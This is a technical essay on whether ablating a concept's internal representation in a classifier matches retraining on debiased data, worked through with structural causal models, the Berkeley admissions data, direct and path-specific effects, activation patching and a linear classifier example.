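# When ablating an internal feature matches changing the data a model was trained on

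## Two ways to take a concept out of a model

A neural network classifier learns to assign labels from labelled examples. Training strengthens its reliance on whatever in the examples predicts the label, including properties the developers would rather it ignored. Developers who find such a property have two broad remedies. They can use *ablation*, which means locating the part of the network's internal activity that carries the property and overwriting it with a value that does not depend on the property. Or they can change the training data so that the property no longer predicts the label, and then train again. Ablation usually takes far less work, since the rest of the network stays as it was. Whether the two remedies give the same model depends largely on what caused what in the training data.

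*Bias in Bios* (De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues, 2019) collected nearly 400,000 short biographies from the web to study classifiers that predict people's professions. In its made-up example, a classifier has to predict "nurse" from sentences about Nancy Lee's degree and her experience with surgery and patient support. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024), a paper on finding and editing the internal features that a language model uses, includes an experiment with a training set in which every nurse is a woman and every professor is a man. A classifier can reach perfect accuracy on this set by using words about work, such as "patients" or "lectures", by using "she" and "he", or by using any mixture of the two. All of these rules fit the labels equally well, and their predictions differ only on biographies that break the pattern, such as a male nurse's.

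Gender is here the unwanted *concept*, meaning a property of the input that people can name and label.

### The dataset as a program

A *structural causal model* is a list of assignments, each of which computes one variable from its causes and from chance. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) likens it to a computer program that generates the data. For the biographies the program could be this:

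1. U := the result of a fair coin flip (1 or 0)
2. C := U (the person's gender: 1 for a woman, 0 for a man)
3. Y := U (the profession: 1 for a nurse, 0 for a professor)
4. X := a biography written from C, Y and chance

The coin represents a choice by the person assembling the dataset, who takes each new text from a pile about female nurses or a pile about male professors. In line 4, C determines the name and pronouns, and Y determines the words about work. The trained classifier f then gives the text X a score f(X) between 0 and 1, where 1 means "nurse". Drawing an arrow from each cause to each of its effects turns the program into a *causal graph*.

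Observing means running the program and looking at some of the rows. Everyone in the rows with C = 1 is a nurse, so the probability of "nurse" given "woman" is 1. Intervening means editing the program. Pearl (2009), in *Causal inference in statistics*, writes do(C = 1) for the operation that replaces the assignment for C with the constant 1 and leaves every other line unchanged. In the edited program everyone is a woman, but line 3 still copies the coin, so only half of the women are nurses. The other half are professors, and the original program never produces female professors.

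The two probabilities, 1 and 1/2, differ because the coin is a *confounder*, a common cause that makes gender and profession correlated although neither causes the other. If line 2 flipped its own coin, there would be no common cause, and the women in the data would be nurses exactly as often as the women under do(C = 1). Pearl proves that the probabilities in the data and under intervention agree for any variable whose own causes are independent of the other influences on the outcome.

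Nobody can tell from the rows alone whether there is a confounder. If line 3 were changed to Y := C, gender itself would decide the profession. The program would still produce female nurses and male professors in equal numbers, and no statistical test could distinguish the new dataset from the old one, but do(C = 1) would now produce only nurses. Pearl's general claim is that every causal conclusion rests on some causal assumption that observational data cannot test, and Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, start their review of the field from the same premise. The coin is a safe assumption for a dataset that experimenters assembled from two piles. It is much less safe for biographies scraped from the web, because gender plausibly affects what people study and who hires them. Profession would then be a *mediator*, a variable through which gender acts on the text, and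 it would matter which routes from gender to the prediction a developer wants to close, a choice covered by the theory of path-specific effects.

### The causal concept effect

How much does a given classifier depend on gender? Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, defined a measure for questions of this sort. The *causal concept effect* of C on the classifier f is

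E[f(X) | do(C = 1)] − E[f(X) | do(C = 0)],

where E is the average over the texts that the edited program generates. The classifier itself stays fixed throughout; only its inputs change. The obvious alternative is the difference in conditional means, E[f(X) | C = 1] − E[f(X) | C = 0], which anyone can compute by averaging the scores of the women's biographies and of the men's as they stand. With the original four-line program, three possible classifiers compare as follows.

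| What the score depends on | Difference in conditional means | Causal concept effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Words about work only | 1 | 0 |
| Words about work and pronouns, in equal parts | 1 | 1/2 |
| Pronouns only | 1 | 1 |

The difference in conditional means is useless here, since it is 1 whatever the classifier does.

The same thing happens with trained networks. Goyal and colleagues trained one to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones in images where 90% of the horizontal bars were red and 90% of the vertical bars were green. They could recolour each test image without changing anything else, so they could compute the causal concept effect of colour exactly. The effect was zero because the network, given enough training data, had learned to ignore colour. A popular method called TCAV nevertheless gave colour the maximum score of 1.0. TCAV represents a concept as a direction in the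 space of the network's activations, and its score is the share of a class's examples for which a small step in that direction raises the class's score. Goyal and colleagues suspect that the correlation between colour and class caused the high score. *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar, 2022) notes that a TCAV score shows only whether a concept is related to the prediction, which fits this result. This matters for comparing ablation with retraining, because a concept can predict the label almost perfectly in the training data without the model using it, in which case ablation has nothing to remove.

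As Goyal and colleagues state, the definition only works if one concept can be changed without changing the others. This is difficult with biographies. De-Arteaga and colleagues removed first names and swapped gendered pronouns and titles, which changed between 4.6% and 12.2% of predictions, depending on the type of classifier. They note that this swap shows what the classifier would predict if the text had used the other gender's words. It doesn't show what the classifier would predict if the *person* had been of the other gender, because such a person might have had another career and written a different biography. A *counterfactual input* in the full sense is the same example with the concept changed along with whatever the concept causes, so its content depends on the causal graph one assumes.

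### Kinds of ablation

Suppose the network behind the pronoun-only classifier computes two internal numbers from each text: h_C, which is 1 for feminine pronouns and 0 for masculine ones, and h_Y, which is 1 for nursing words and 0 for academic ones. The final layer outputs h_C. Ablating gender means overwriting h_C, and the result depends on what replaces it. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) lists the common choices.

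Zero ablation sets h_C to 0. This value is the same for every text, as an ablation requires, but it is also this network's value for men, so the network labels every biography a professor's. Mean ablation sets h_C to its average over a dataset, here 1/2, so every biography gets the undecided score of 1/2. Resample ablation copies h_C from another biography picked at random, which turns the prediction into a coin flip. Some researchers add random noise to the activity instead. In *activation patching*, which Geiger and colleagues call an interchange intervention, the experimenter chooses the other input deliberately. If it is the same biography with the pronouns swapped, the network outputs exactly what it would have output on the swapped text.

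In real networks a concept seldom sits in one number. It is more often spread over many of them, and researchers look for a direction v in the space of activations along which the concept varies. Linear projection removes the component of the activation vector h along that direction. With v scaled to length 1, the formula is

h′ = h − (h · v)v,

and everything perpendicular to v stays as it was. Projection is the usual tool of *concept erasure*, which aims to transform a representation so that a given class of predictors, typically linear ones, can no longer recover the concept. Geiger and colleagues count an erasure as successful only if the behaviour that depends on the concept degrades and other behaviour does not change. The second half of that test is the harder one, because a direction that carries gender may carry profession as well. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents*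 (2025) relates a finding of this kind from earlier work: edits to the internal representations of the language model GPT-2-XL, meant to switch the gender of the person in a biography, sometimes changed the person's profession too.

### Kinds of data intervention

In a data intervention, the developers rewrite the program that generates the training set, then train a new classifier on its output. The classifier f therefore changes too, whereas it stays fixed in the causal concept effect.

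*Balancing* replaces the line C := U with C := a second, independent coin flip. Men and women are then equally common in both professions, and gender no longer predicts the label. In practice people balance by discarding rows. To build a balanced set for testing how well a classifier could guess gender, De-Arteaga and colleagues kept the 21 professions with at least 1,000 biographies of each gender and drew 1,000 of each. *Reweighting* keeps all the rows but weights each row with gender c and profession y in proportion to P(c)P(y)/P(c, y). This gives rare combinations more weight and makes gender and profession independent in the weighted data.

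Neither method works on the dataset of female nurses and male professors, because it has no male nurses to sample or give more weight. *Sparse Feature Circuits* makes this a main argument for editing the model, since nearly all earlier methods for dealing with unwanted signals need some labelled data in which the unwanted signal predicts the label less well than the intended one.

*Counterfactual augmentation* supplies the missing rows. For each biography, the developers add a copy with the gender changed and the label kept, so a female nurse's biography gets a copy about a male nurse. This only addresses the gender cues that the rewriting changes. De-Arteaga and colleagues deleted first names, pronouns and titles from their biographies but left words such as "husband" and "mother", and classifiers could still guess the person's gender about two times in three, against one in two by chance.

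*Filtering* removes from the training data any examples or passages that contain the concept. It often suits a topic or a skill better than a property like gender. For example, removing the women from the opening dataset would also remove the nurses. Even where filtering is feasible, it produces a model trained on no examples of the concept, whereas balancing produces one trained on many examples in which the concept doesn't help predict the label. There is no reason to expect the two models to behave alike on a text that contains the concept.

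### Four things to compare

Discussions of "removing" a concept tend to run together four different things:

- The *ablated model* is the original network with the concept's representation overwritten and every weight left as it was.
- The *unchanged model on counterfactual inputs* is the original network, unedited, on texts in which the concept has a different value.
- The *ablated model after refitting* has the same ablation, but the developers have trained the final classifier again on the ablated representation. The *encoder*, the part of the network that computes the representation, stays frozen.
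- The *debiased-data model* comes out of the original training procedure run on data in which the concept no longer predicts the label.

In *CausaLM*, Feder, Oved and colleagues (2021) used two causal graphs to distinguish editing texts from editing representations. The intervention changes how concepts produce the text in one graph, and how they produce the representation in the other. They chose to edit the representation because realistic counterfactual texts were so hard to generate. Refitting the classifier after such an edit is often an optional last step. For example, *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) trained a linear profession classifier on internal features of the language model Gemma-2-2B, set the features judged to be about gender to zero, and tested the classifier with and without retraining. *Sparse Feature Circuits* also tests both versions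 and compares them with a classifier trained on balanced biographies.

The pronoun-only network shows how far apart the four can lie. Suppose that the ablation is mean ablation, that refitting uses the original confounded data, and that training on balanced data leads the network to the words about work, the only thing that predicts the label there. The predictions for the four possible kinds of people are these:

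| | Female nurse | Male professor | Male nurse | Female professor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original model | nurse | professor | professor | nurse |
| Unchanged model, pronouns swapped | professor | nurse | nurse | professor |
| Ablated model | undecided | undecided | undecided | undecided |
| Ablated model after refitting | nurse | professor | nurse | professor |
| Debiased-data model | nurse | professor | nurse | professor |

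Refitting works here because h_C is now constant, so h_Y is the only number left that varies with the label. The new final layer therefore has to use h_Y, even though the training data are as confounded as before.

Whether two of these "match" depends on the standard, and equal accuracy is the loosest. On a test set with equal numbers of all four kinds of people, the unchanged model with swapped pronouns is right half the time. So is the ablated model if it breaks ties at random, even though the first model always follows the pronouns and the second ignores them. High accuracy limits how much two models can disagree, but two classifiers that are each right on 90% of the examples in a two-way task can still disagree on as many as 20% of them.

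The natural standard for comparing the ablated model with counterfactual inputs is whether both interventions change the score by the same amount on average. Here the swap moves every score by 1, and mean ablation moves it by 1/2, because the mean lies halfway between "he" and "she". A researcher who used the ablation to estimate the effect of swapping gender would be wrong by a factor of two. Patching h_C from the swapped text gives the same prediction as the swap on every example. Feder and colleagues use a different condition for their edited representation, which is that the classifier should give the same score to a text and to its counterfactual. The ablated model and the debiased-data model both meet this condition perfectly and have a causal concept effect of zero, but the ablated model can no longer do the task.

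It is reasonable to want the ablated model, refitted or not, to make the same prediction as the debiased-data model on every example. In the table, the refitted version does this, while the bare ablation fails on all four groups. The two ablated versions share an encoder, so the gap between them comes entirely from the final layer. It shows how much useful information the ablated representation still held that the old final layer was not using. The unchanged model on swapped texts should not be expected to match either of the models that get everyone right, because it still depends on gender and has only been given the other value. It agrees with them on male nurses and female professors and disagrees on everyone else.

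Equal internals is the strictest standard. The ablated model trivially meets it when compared with its own refitted version, up to the final layer. To meet it when compared with the unchanged model on counterfactual inputs, the ablated model would need the same activity everywhere downstream of the ablated part. Networks from separate training runs are harder to compare because the order of their internal units is arbitrary, so someone first has to work out which parts correspond. For the related problem of matching a network to a simple algorithm, Geiger and colleagues define a graded test that patches corresponding parts in both and counts how often the outputs agree. They also stress that two models can behave identically but have different internal structure. The models in the last two rows of the table may well be such a pair. The refitted model's encoder still computes h_C for every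 biography, and only the ablation keeps it from reaching the output, but a network trained on balanced data from the start may never have learned to compute it.

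## Direct, indirect and path-specific effects, worked on university admissions

Graduate admission at the University of California, Berkeley is the usual example for distinguishing the routes by which gender can affect an outcome. In the fall of 1973, the university admitted about 44% of the men who applied and 35% of the women. As Bhadane, Mooij and colleagues recount in *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (2025), Peter Bickel and his co-authors then examined each department separately and found no significant difference between the sexes. Women had applied more often to departments that rejected most of their applicants.

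In the causal graph, sex (S) influences admission (A) both directly and through a mediator, the choice of department (D). Discrimination by the people who decide on applications would act through the direct path S → A. The indirect path S → D → A includes whatever leads women and men to apply to different departments. Even with the direct path closed, some people would consider the outcome unfair. *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (2018) cites Bickel's conclusion that upbringing and education steered women towards crowded and poorly funded fields, which is a reason to object to the indirect path too.

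*Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions?* (Freedman, Pisani and Purves, 1998) gives the figures for the six largest departments. The last column and the totals follow from the rounded rates it reports.

| Department | Male applicants | Admitted | Female applicants | Admitted | Difference (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 825 | 62% | 108 | 82% | +20 |
| B | 560 | 63% | 25 | 68% | +5 |
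| C | 325 | 37% | 593 | 34% | −3 |
| D | 417 | 33% | 375 | 35% | +2 |
| E | 191 | 28% | 393 | 24% | −4 |
| F | 373 | 6% | 341 | 7% | +1 |
| All six | 2,691 | 44.5% | 1,835 | 30.3% | −14.2 |

### Controlled and natural effects

Suppose for now that no hidden variable influences two of S, D and A at once. The *controlled direct effect* is the change in admission when everyone applies to the same department d and only sex changes:

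CDE(d) = E[A | do(S = woman, D = d)] − E[A | do(S = man, D = d)].

Under the no-hidden-causes assumption, we can get both terms from the observed rates, so the last column of the table lists the six controlled direct effects. Some are positive and others are negative.

A *natural direct effect* lets each applicant keep the department they would have chosen anyway. *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (2015) traces the idea to *Identifiability and exchangeability for direct and indirect effects* (Robins and Greenland, 1992) and notes that they called it the "pure" direct effect. The present name comes from Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, which first appeared in 2001. Write D(s) for the department an applicant would choose with sex s, and A(s, d) for the decision on an applicant of sex s in department d. Taking men as the reference group, the natural direct and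 indirect effects are

NDE = E[A(woman, D(man))] − E[A(man, D(man))],

NIE = E[A(man, D(woman))] − E[A(man, D(man))].

The direct effect changes the sex on the application form and leaves the choice of department alone. The indirect effect does the opposite. Pearl shows that with no hidden common causes both reduce to sums over observed rates, now known as the mediation formulas:

NDE = Σ_d [E(A | woman, d) − E(A | man, d)] · P(d | man),

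NIE = Σ_d E(A | man, d) · [P(d | woman) − P(d | man)].

All the ingredients are in the table of departments. Combining each sex's admission rates with each sex's choices gives four overall rates:

| | Men's choice of departments | Women's choice of departments |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Men's admission rates | 44.5% | 30.3% |
| Women's admission rates | 51.5% | 30.3% |

The natural direct effect is the step down the left column, +7.0 points, and the natural indirect effect is the step along the top row, −14.2 points. They add up to −7.2, but the total effect, from the top left to the bottom right, is −14.2. The sum differs from the total because the direct effect depends on the department. Women's 20-point advantage in department A is weighted by the 31% of men who applied there in the left column, but by the 6% of women who did in the right. Pearl's exact relation takes the direct effect and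 subtracts the indirect effect of the reverse change, from woman to man. That is the step from right to left along the bottom row, +21.2 points, so the total is 7.0 − 21.2 = −14.2. In a linear model, reversing a change only flips the sign of its effect, so the direct and indirect effects add up to the total.

An analyst who kept the women's choices of department would find a direct effect of zero, since the two rates in the right column are equal. Bhadane and colleagues point out that a natural direct effect can vanish even when individual departments treat the sexes differently, if some favour men and others favour women. The six departments come very close to this, because under the women's choices the differences in C and E almost cancel those in the other four. Freedman and colleagues weight the departments by all applicants together and get 39% for men and 43% for women, a direct effect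 of about +4. *Direct and Indirect Effects of Sequential Treatments* (2012) uses the term *standardized* direct effect when the analyst chooses the distribution of the mediator. The natural effect is the special case that uses the reference group's distribution.

So the same admission rates give a direct effect of 0, 4 or 7 points, and the right one depends on what the analyst wants to know. Pearl quotes an American court saying that the central question in a discrimination case is whether the employer would have treated a person of another race the same way if everything else had been the same. He reads this as a question about the natural direct effect. Natural and controlled direct effects can differ, as his medical example shows. A drug works only in combination with aspirin, and a patient takes aspirin only when on the drug, because the drug causes headaches. The natural direct effect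 is zero for this patient, who would take no aspirin without the drug, but the controlled direct effect with aspirin fixed at a normal dose is positive.

We can't define a controlled *indirect* effect in this way, because no constant value of D blocks the arrow S → A while leaving S → D → A open. Pearl solves this by deactivating arrows instead of fixing variables. For instance, a law against asking applicants about their sex would deactivate S → A if nothing else on the form revealed their sex. The natural indirect effect predicts the difference in admission rates between the sexes that would remain.

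### Conditioning on the department and setting it

The mediation formulas use data on women and men who chose a department to predict what would happen if people had to apply there. William Kruskal objected to this step in an exchange with Bickel that Bhadane and colleagues describe. If something else influences both the choice of department and admission, comparing applicants within departments gives the wrong answer. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* gives the plausible example that the women who applied to engineering in 1973 were better qualified than the men.

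A made-up university shows the mechanism. Half of the applicants of each sex are well prepared. Every department admits 60% of the well prepared and 20% of the others, whatever their sex. Three quarters of the men choose engineering and the rest choose history, regardless of preparation. Women choose engineering if they are well prepared and history if they are not.

| Admission rate | Engineering | History |
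| --- | --- | --- |
| Men who chose the department | 40% | 40% |
| Women who chose the department | 60% | 20% |
| Men, if everyone has to apply there | 40% | 40% |
| Women, if everyone has to apply there | 40% | 40% |

Setting the department shows that neither department favours either sex, but conditioning on it makes engineering appear to favour women by 20 points and history appear to favour men by 20. Sex and preparation are independent among all applicants, but both influence the choice of department, so they become associated among people who made the same choice. In engineering, women are more likely than men to be well prepared, and good preparation leads to admission. Conditioning has therefore opened a path from S to A through preparation. Setting the department removes the arrows into D, so the department then carries no information about who is well prepared. The mediation formula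 uses the conditional differences, so with the men's choices as weights it gives ¾ · 20 − ¼ · 20 = +10 points, although the true natural direct effect is zero.

The same mechanism can hide discrimination. If engineering admitted only 40% of well-prepared women, its observed admission rates would be 40% for both sexes, and the department would look fair. But if everyone were made to apply there, it would admit 30% of the women and 40% of the men.

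How much can the Berkeley data show, then, if there may be a hidden common cause of D and A? Bhadane and colleagues use a test that needs no assumption about it. If sex influences admission only through the department, and nothing hidden connects sex to admission, then every department d must satisfy

max_s P(d, admitted | s) + max_s P(d, rejected | s) ≤ 1.

They also prove the converse for two sexes, two outcomes and any number of departments. Whenever the inequalities hold, some model without a direct effect fits the data. In the six departments the left side never exceeds about a third, so a hidden common cause could account for every difference between the sexes in the table, including the 20 points in department A. The data also cannot rule out discrimination that such a cause conceals.

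Measured covariates W, such as earlier grades, can solve the problem if they account for the common causes. The mediation formula for the natural direct effect then becomes an average over W,

NDE = Σ_w Σ_d [E(A | woman, d, w) − E(A | man, d, w)] · P(d | man, w) · P(w),

and the following assumptions are enough to justify it:

1. Within each level of W, nothing hidden influences both sex and department, or both sex and admission.
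2. Within each level of W, nothing hidden influences both department and admission.
3. Neither sex nor department influences anything in W.
4. Within each level of W, A(woman, d) is independent of D(man).
5. Women and men with every value of w apply to every department that matters.

The fourth assumption is strange because it relates how a committee would treat an applicant as a woman to the department the same applicant would choose as a man, and no experiment can observe both. Pearl derives it from the assumption that the chance influences on different variables are independent of one another. Identifying the controlled direct effect does not require the fourth assumption, since a trial that randomised both sex on the form and department would measure A(s, d) directly. Robins and Greenland prove that randomising only the exposure is never enough to identify natural effects without special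 assumptions. When exposure and mediator interact, randomising both is not enough either.

### The recanting witness

Direct and indirect effects are the simplest *path-specific effects*. In Pearl's general definition, the analyst first selects the arrows along which a change of sex may act. The analyst computes every variable with S = man and stores the results, then computes every variable again with S = woman, but uses the stored value along every arrow outside the selection. The resulting change in A is the path-specific effect.

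Let M record whether an applicant took advanced maths at school. Sex influences M, and M influences both the choice of department and the committee's decision. To isolate the effect of sex on admission through S → M → D → A, we have to exclude the committee's direct response to the maths courses. The choice of department must then depend on the courses the applicant would have taken as a woman, while the committee judges the courses the applicant would have taken as a man.

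Avin, Shpitser and Pearl (2005), in *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects*, prove that no experiment can determine such an effect. Their counterexample consists of two models, and it carries over to admissions as follows. In both models there are three equally common types of applicant:

| Type | Model 1: maths as a man | Model 1: maths as a woman | Model 2: maths as a man | Model 2: maths as a woman |
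| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | no | yes | yes | yes |
| 2 | yes | no | yes | no |
| 3 | yes | no | no | no |

In both models, two thirds of men and one third of women take maths. Applicants choose engineering exactly when they have taken maths. The committee admits everyone who has taken maths or applied to engineering, and half of everyone else. If all applicants are men, it admits 2/3 + 1/3 · 1/2 = 5/6 of them.

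Now the department depends on the courses the applicant would take as a woman, while the committee sees the courses he would take as a man. In model 1, every type of applicant would take maths either as a man or as a woman, but not both, so everyone is admitted and the path-specific effect is 1 − 5/6, or about +17 percentage points. In model 2, everyone who would take maths as a woman would also take it as a man, so the admission rate stays at 5/6 and the effect is zero. Yet the models predict the same results for every experiment that sets any combination of sex, maths and department, and differ only in which men would have taken maths as women.

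Avin and colleagues call M a *recanting witness*, after a witness who changes their story. In general, a recanting witness is a variable that the cause reaches along a selected path and that reaches the outcome along both a selected path and an unselected one. The effect is not identifiable if such a variable exists. Otherwise, experiments suffice to compute it, provided the model has no hidden common causes. This settled a problem that Pearl had left open in 2001. *Causal Diagrams for Interference* (2014) explains that, for ordinary natural effects, the condition for identifiability is that the treatment must not cause a confounder of the mediator and the outcome. The maths courses are such a confounder, so adding them to the Berkeley graph would also make the natural direct effect of sex unidentifiable. Avin and colleagues mention that linear models are an exception, because the contributions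 of different paths add up and only averages matter.

### Closing a path in the data or in the predictor

Fairness researchers who adopted these definitions had to decide where to remove the effect along an unfair path. Bhadane and colleagues name Nabi and Shpitser (2018) and Chiappa (2019) among those who built on the natural direct effect. Nabi and Shpitser change the distribution from which the predictor learns to a "fair world", the distribution closest to the observed one in which the effect along the unfair path is zero or nearly zero. Chiappa leaves the training data unchanged and corrects the predictor's inputs at prediction time, giving each mediator on the unfair path the value it would have had for the same person with sex at its reference value.

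Suppose a test score equals an applicant's ability, minus 2 points for women because schools coached girls less, and the university rates applicants by their score. A woman who scores 9 has an ability of 11, so Chiappa's correction adds back the 2 points and rates her 11. A predictor retrained in the fair world, where nobody loses the 2 points, still learns that the rating equals the score. If it is then given her actual score, it rates her 9, just as it did before retraining, because the unfairness is in the scores and hers still comes from the unfair world.

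Nabi and Shpitser anticipate this difficulty. Their predictor averages over the variables that are distributed differently in the two worlds instead of using each applicant's own values. In the example, everyone gets a rating of 10. This matches Chiappa's correction on average for women and for men, but it discards the score's information about each person, which Chiappa set out to keep. If both methods start from the same correct causal model, they agree on every individual when the affected mediator adds no information beyond the other inputs. They also agree in the example if the fair-world predictor receives corrected scores. Correcting a score requires recovering the applicant's ability from it, which is easy when the penalty is a known constant. But a woman's application to history does not determine which department she would have chosen as a man, so Chiappa fits a model with hidden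 variables to infer the person-specific part.

### Fixing, patching and resampling an activation

In a neural network the cause can be a change to the text, the mediator an internal activation and the outcome the score. Let x be a man's biography and x′ the same biography with its gendered names and pronouns swapped. Write h(x) for the activation on x, and f(x, h) for the score on x when a researcher overwrites that activation with h. The kinds of ablation then correspond to kinds of direct effect:

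- Fixing the activation to a constant c in both runs gives a controlled direct effect, f(x′, c) − f(x, c). Zero and mean ablation are of this kind.
- Patching h(x) into the run on x′ gives a natural direct effect, f(x′, h(x)) − f(x, h(x)). Patching h(x′) into the run on x gives the natural indirect effect, f(x, h(x′)) − f(x, h(x)).
- Resampling the activation from other texts and averaging gives an *interventional* effect. The mediator comes from a distribution and not from the counterfactual version of the same text.

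The results can differ even in a tiny network. Let h_C mark feminine pronouns as before, and let h_N be 1 for feminine names and 0 for masculine ones. The network outputs 1 ("nurse") if h_C + h_N is greater than 1.4 and 0 otherwise. Changing the whole text from masculine to feminine therefore raises the score from 0 to 1. How much of this change bypasses h_C?

| Value of h_C in both runs | Kind of direct effect | Result |
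| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (zero ablation) | controlled | 0 |
| 1/2 (mean ablation) | controlled | 1 |
| its value on the man's biography (patching) | natural | 0 |
| its value on a random text, half of them about women (resampling) | interventional | 1/2 |

A researcher could correctly report that none, half or all of the effect bypasses the pronoun feature, depending on which quantity they measure.

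Ablating the feature on a single text, without swapping anything, changes the score by f(x, c) − f(x, h(x)). This equals the natural indirect effect of the swap if c = h(x′). In the pronoun-only network, the mean was not h(x′), so mean ablation understated the effect of the swap.

The assumptions that cause so much trouble at Berkeley mostly hold automatically inside a network. Rountree, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models*, prove this for a network that they attach to a frozen one. All information has to pass through a set of concept vectors M on its way to the output Ŷ. They write the computation as

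Z = f(X, U_f), M = g(Z, U_g), Ŷ = h(M, U_h),

where Z is the frozen network's last internal layer and the U terms are random noise, for instance from dropout. If U_h is independent of the input and of all earlier noise, then Ŷ(m), the output with M set to m, is independent of M given X. The proof is short. Once m is fixed, Ŷ(m) = h(m, U_h) depends only on U_h, and U_h has no connection to anything that produced M. This property, called *ignorability*, is the second of the assumptions listed for the admissions data.

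In networks with routes around the mediator, earlier layers feed both the activation and the output, so the two have common causes. Researchers can record all of these causes. They can also run the same network on x and x′ with the same noise and combine activations from the two runs, which lets them compute f(x′, h(x)) directly. The Berkeley counterpart would require one person to apply both as a woman and as a man. For the same reason, a recanting witness doesn't prevent researchers from computing path-specific effects in a network. They still have to overwrite the activation. If they only sort texts by the activation's value and compare the scores, they are conditioning on the activation, and the comparison also reflects everything else that differs between the texts.

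Setting a concept vector to zero also differs from deleting it. Rountree and colleagues show this for their output layer, which uses attention to form a weighted average of the concept vectors. A zeroed vector contributes nothing to the average but keeps a positive weight, because the weights are proportional to exponentials and e⁰ = 1. Zeroing one concept therefore rescales the contributions of all the others.

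Ignorability concerns only the step from the activation to the output, not the step from the concept in the world to the activation. Rountree and colleagues explicitly leave effects in the data-generating process to future work. One of their experiments shows how easily a network can recognise concepts accurately without its output depending mainly on the concepts present. On a flight-control task, an earlier network of similar design recognised two pairs of pilots' manoeuvres with 91% and 98% accuracy, but the concepts actually present accounted for only half of the effect on its output, as would be expected if the effect were spread evenly over all four concepts.

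Conversely, an activation can strongly affect the output without representing what its label suggests. Suppose a network trained only on female nurses and male professors has an activation that responds equally strongly to "she" and "ward". A researcher who finds it by comparing women's biographies with men's will call it the gender feature. Patching measures the activation's effect on the score without confounding. But ablating it also removes some of the network's information about nursing, because the coin flip had already tied gender to profession in the training data.

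## A linear classifier in which both interventions can be computed

With two or three features, we can compute by hand how ablation, refitting and retraining affect a linear classifier. Let Y be profession (1 for a nurse, −1 for a professor) and A be gender (1 for a woman, −1 for a man). Both values of each variable are equally common, so the means are zero and the correlation is r = E[YA]. A hidden common cause produces this correlation, as the coin did in the opening dataset, but the correlation no longer has to be perfect. At r = 0.8, 90% of nurses are women and 90% of professors are men, while debiased data have r = 0.

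A frozen encoder turns each biography into up to three numbers:

- z1 = Y + e1 is a core feature, for instance one that tracks words about work.
- za = A + ea is the concept feature, which tracks names and pronouns.
- z2 = Y + A + e2 is a mixed feature. It could track words like "caring", if these were more common both in nurses' biographies and in women's.

The noise terms e1, e2 and ea are independent and have mean zero. The variance is 1 for e1 and e2 and 0.25 for ea, so gender is easier to infer from a biography than profession is.

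The final layer multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. A positive score means "nurse". Population least squares chooses the weights that minimise the average squared difference between Y and the score over an unlimited supply of biographies. Setting the derivative for each weight to zero gives one equation per feature,

Σ_j Cov(z_i, z_j) · w_j = Cov(z_i, Y).

There is no intercept because every mean is zero.

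### An isolated concept

Suppose first that the encoder computes only z1 and za. Their variances are 2 and 1.25 and their covariance is r, so the equations are

2·w1 + r·wa = 1,

r·w1 + 1.25·wa = r,

and the solution is

w1 = (1.25 − r²) / (2.5 − r²), wa = r / (2.5 − r²).

At r = 0.8 this gives w1 ≈ 0.328 and wa ≈ 0.430. On debiased data the weights are 0.5 and 0.

Mean ablation sets za to 0 and leaves a score of 0.328·z1, while the debiased-data model's score is 0.5·z1. These scores always have the same sign, so the two models make the same decision about every biography, but the ablated model's scores are 34% smaller. Refitting the ablated model on the same biased data removes this difference, because with za constant only the equation 2·w1 = 1 remains, which gives a weight of 0.5.

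The ablation changes the decisions a lot. With Gaussian noise, the original model correctly classifies 97.3% of the people who fit the pattern (female nurses and male professors) and 39.7% of those who don't (male nurses and female professors). The ablated model correctly classifies 84.1% of each group.

The decisions would also agree with many core features instead of one. If the remaining features are related to gender only through profession, then Cov(z_i, za) = r·Cov(z_i, Y) for each of them. Moving the za term to the right-hand side of each equation multiplies that side by 1 − r·wa, so biased training scales all the core weights by the same factor, 0.656 in the example.

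Without refitting, this agreement can fail in two ways. First, overwriting za with 1, the average value for women, adds 0.430 to every score. The model then labels anyone with z1 above −1.31 a nurse, including 62% of the professors. Second, the agreement fails when gender predicts the profession perfectly. With r = 1 and no noise in za, the weights are 0 and 1, so ablation gives everyone a score of zero. This is the linear version of the pronoun-only network from the opening example.

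### A feature that carries both

Now add z2. Its variance is 3 + 2r, and its covariance with each of z1, za and Y is 1 + r. The equations become

2·w1 + (1 + r)·w2 + r·wa = 1,

(1 + r)·w1 + (3 + 2r)·w2 + (1 + r)·wa = 1 + r,

r·w1 + (1 + r)·w2 + 1.25·wa = r.

Changing A from −1 to 1 raises both z2 and za by 2, so the causal concept effect of gender on the score is 2(w2 + wa). The table gives the solutions at r = 0.8, except in the last row, where r = 0. The accuracies are again calculated for Gaussian noise.

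| Model | w1 | w2 | wa | Effect of flipping A | Accuracy where A = Y | Accuracy where A = −Y |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Biased data | 0.218 | 0.252 | 0.137 | 0.78 | 99.4% | 59.4% |
| za ablated | 0.218 | 0.252 | 0 | 0.50 | 98.5% | 74.3% |
| za ablated, refitted | 0.228 | 0.302 | 0 | 0.60 | 98.6% | 72.7% |
| Debiased data | 0.353 | 0.294 | −0.235 | 0.12 | 93.2% | 89.3% |

Ablation no longer closely matches the debiased-data model, and refitting worsens the match on both the concept effect and the accuracy for people who break the pattern. The debiased-data model is the least sensitive to gender of the four, and it achieves this with a substantial weight on the gender feature.

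### The concept feature as a correction term

At r = 0 the third equation reads w2 + 1.25·wa = 0, so wa = −0.8·w2. The debiased-data model's score is therefore

0.353·z1 + 0.294·(z2 − 0.8·za).

The term 0.8·za is the best linear estimate of A from za. The model subtracts this estimate from z2 to measure the profession more accurately. Because za is noisy, the estimate is scaled down and leaves a fifth of gender's contribution to z2 in place, which accounts for the remaining effect of 0.12. Ablating za prevents this correction, and in the debiased-data model it would raise the effect of gender from 0.12 to 0.59.

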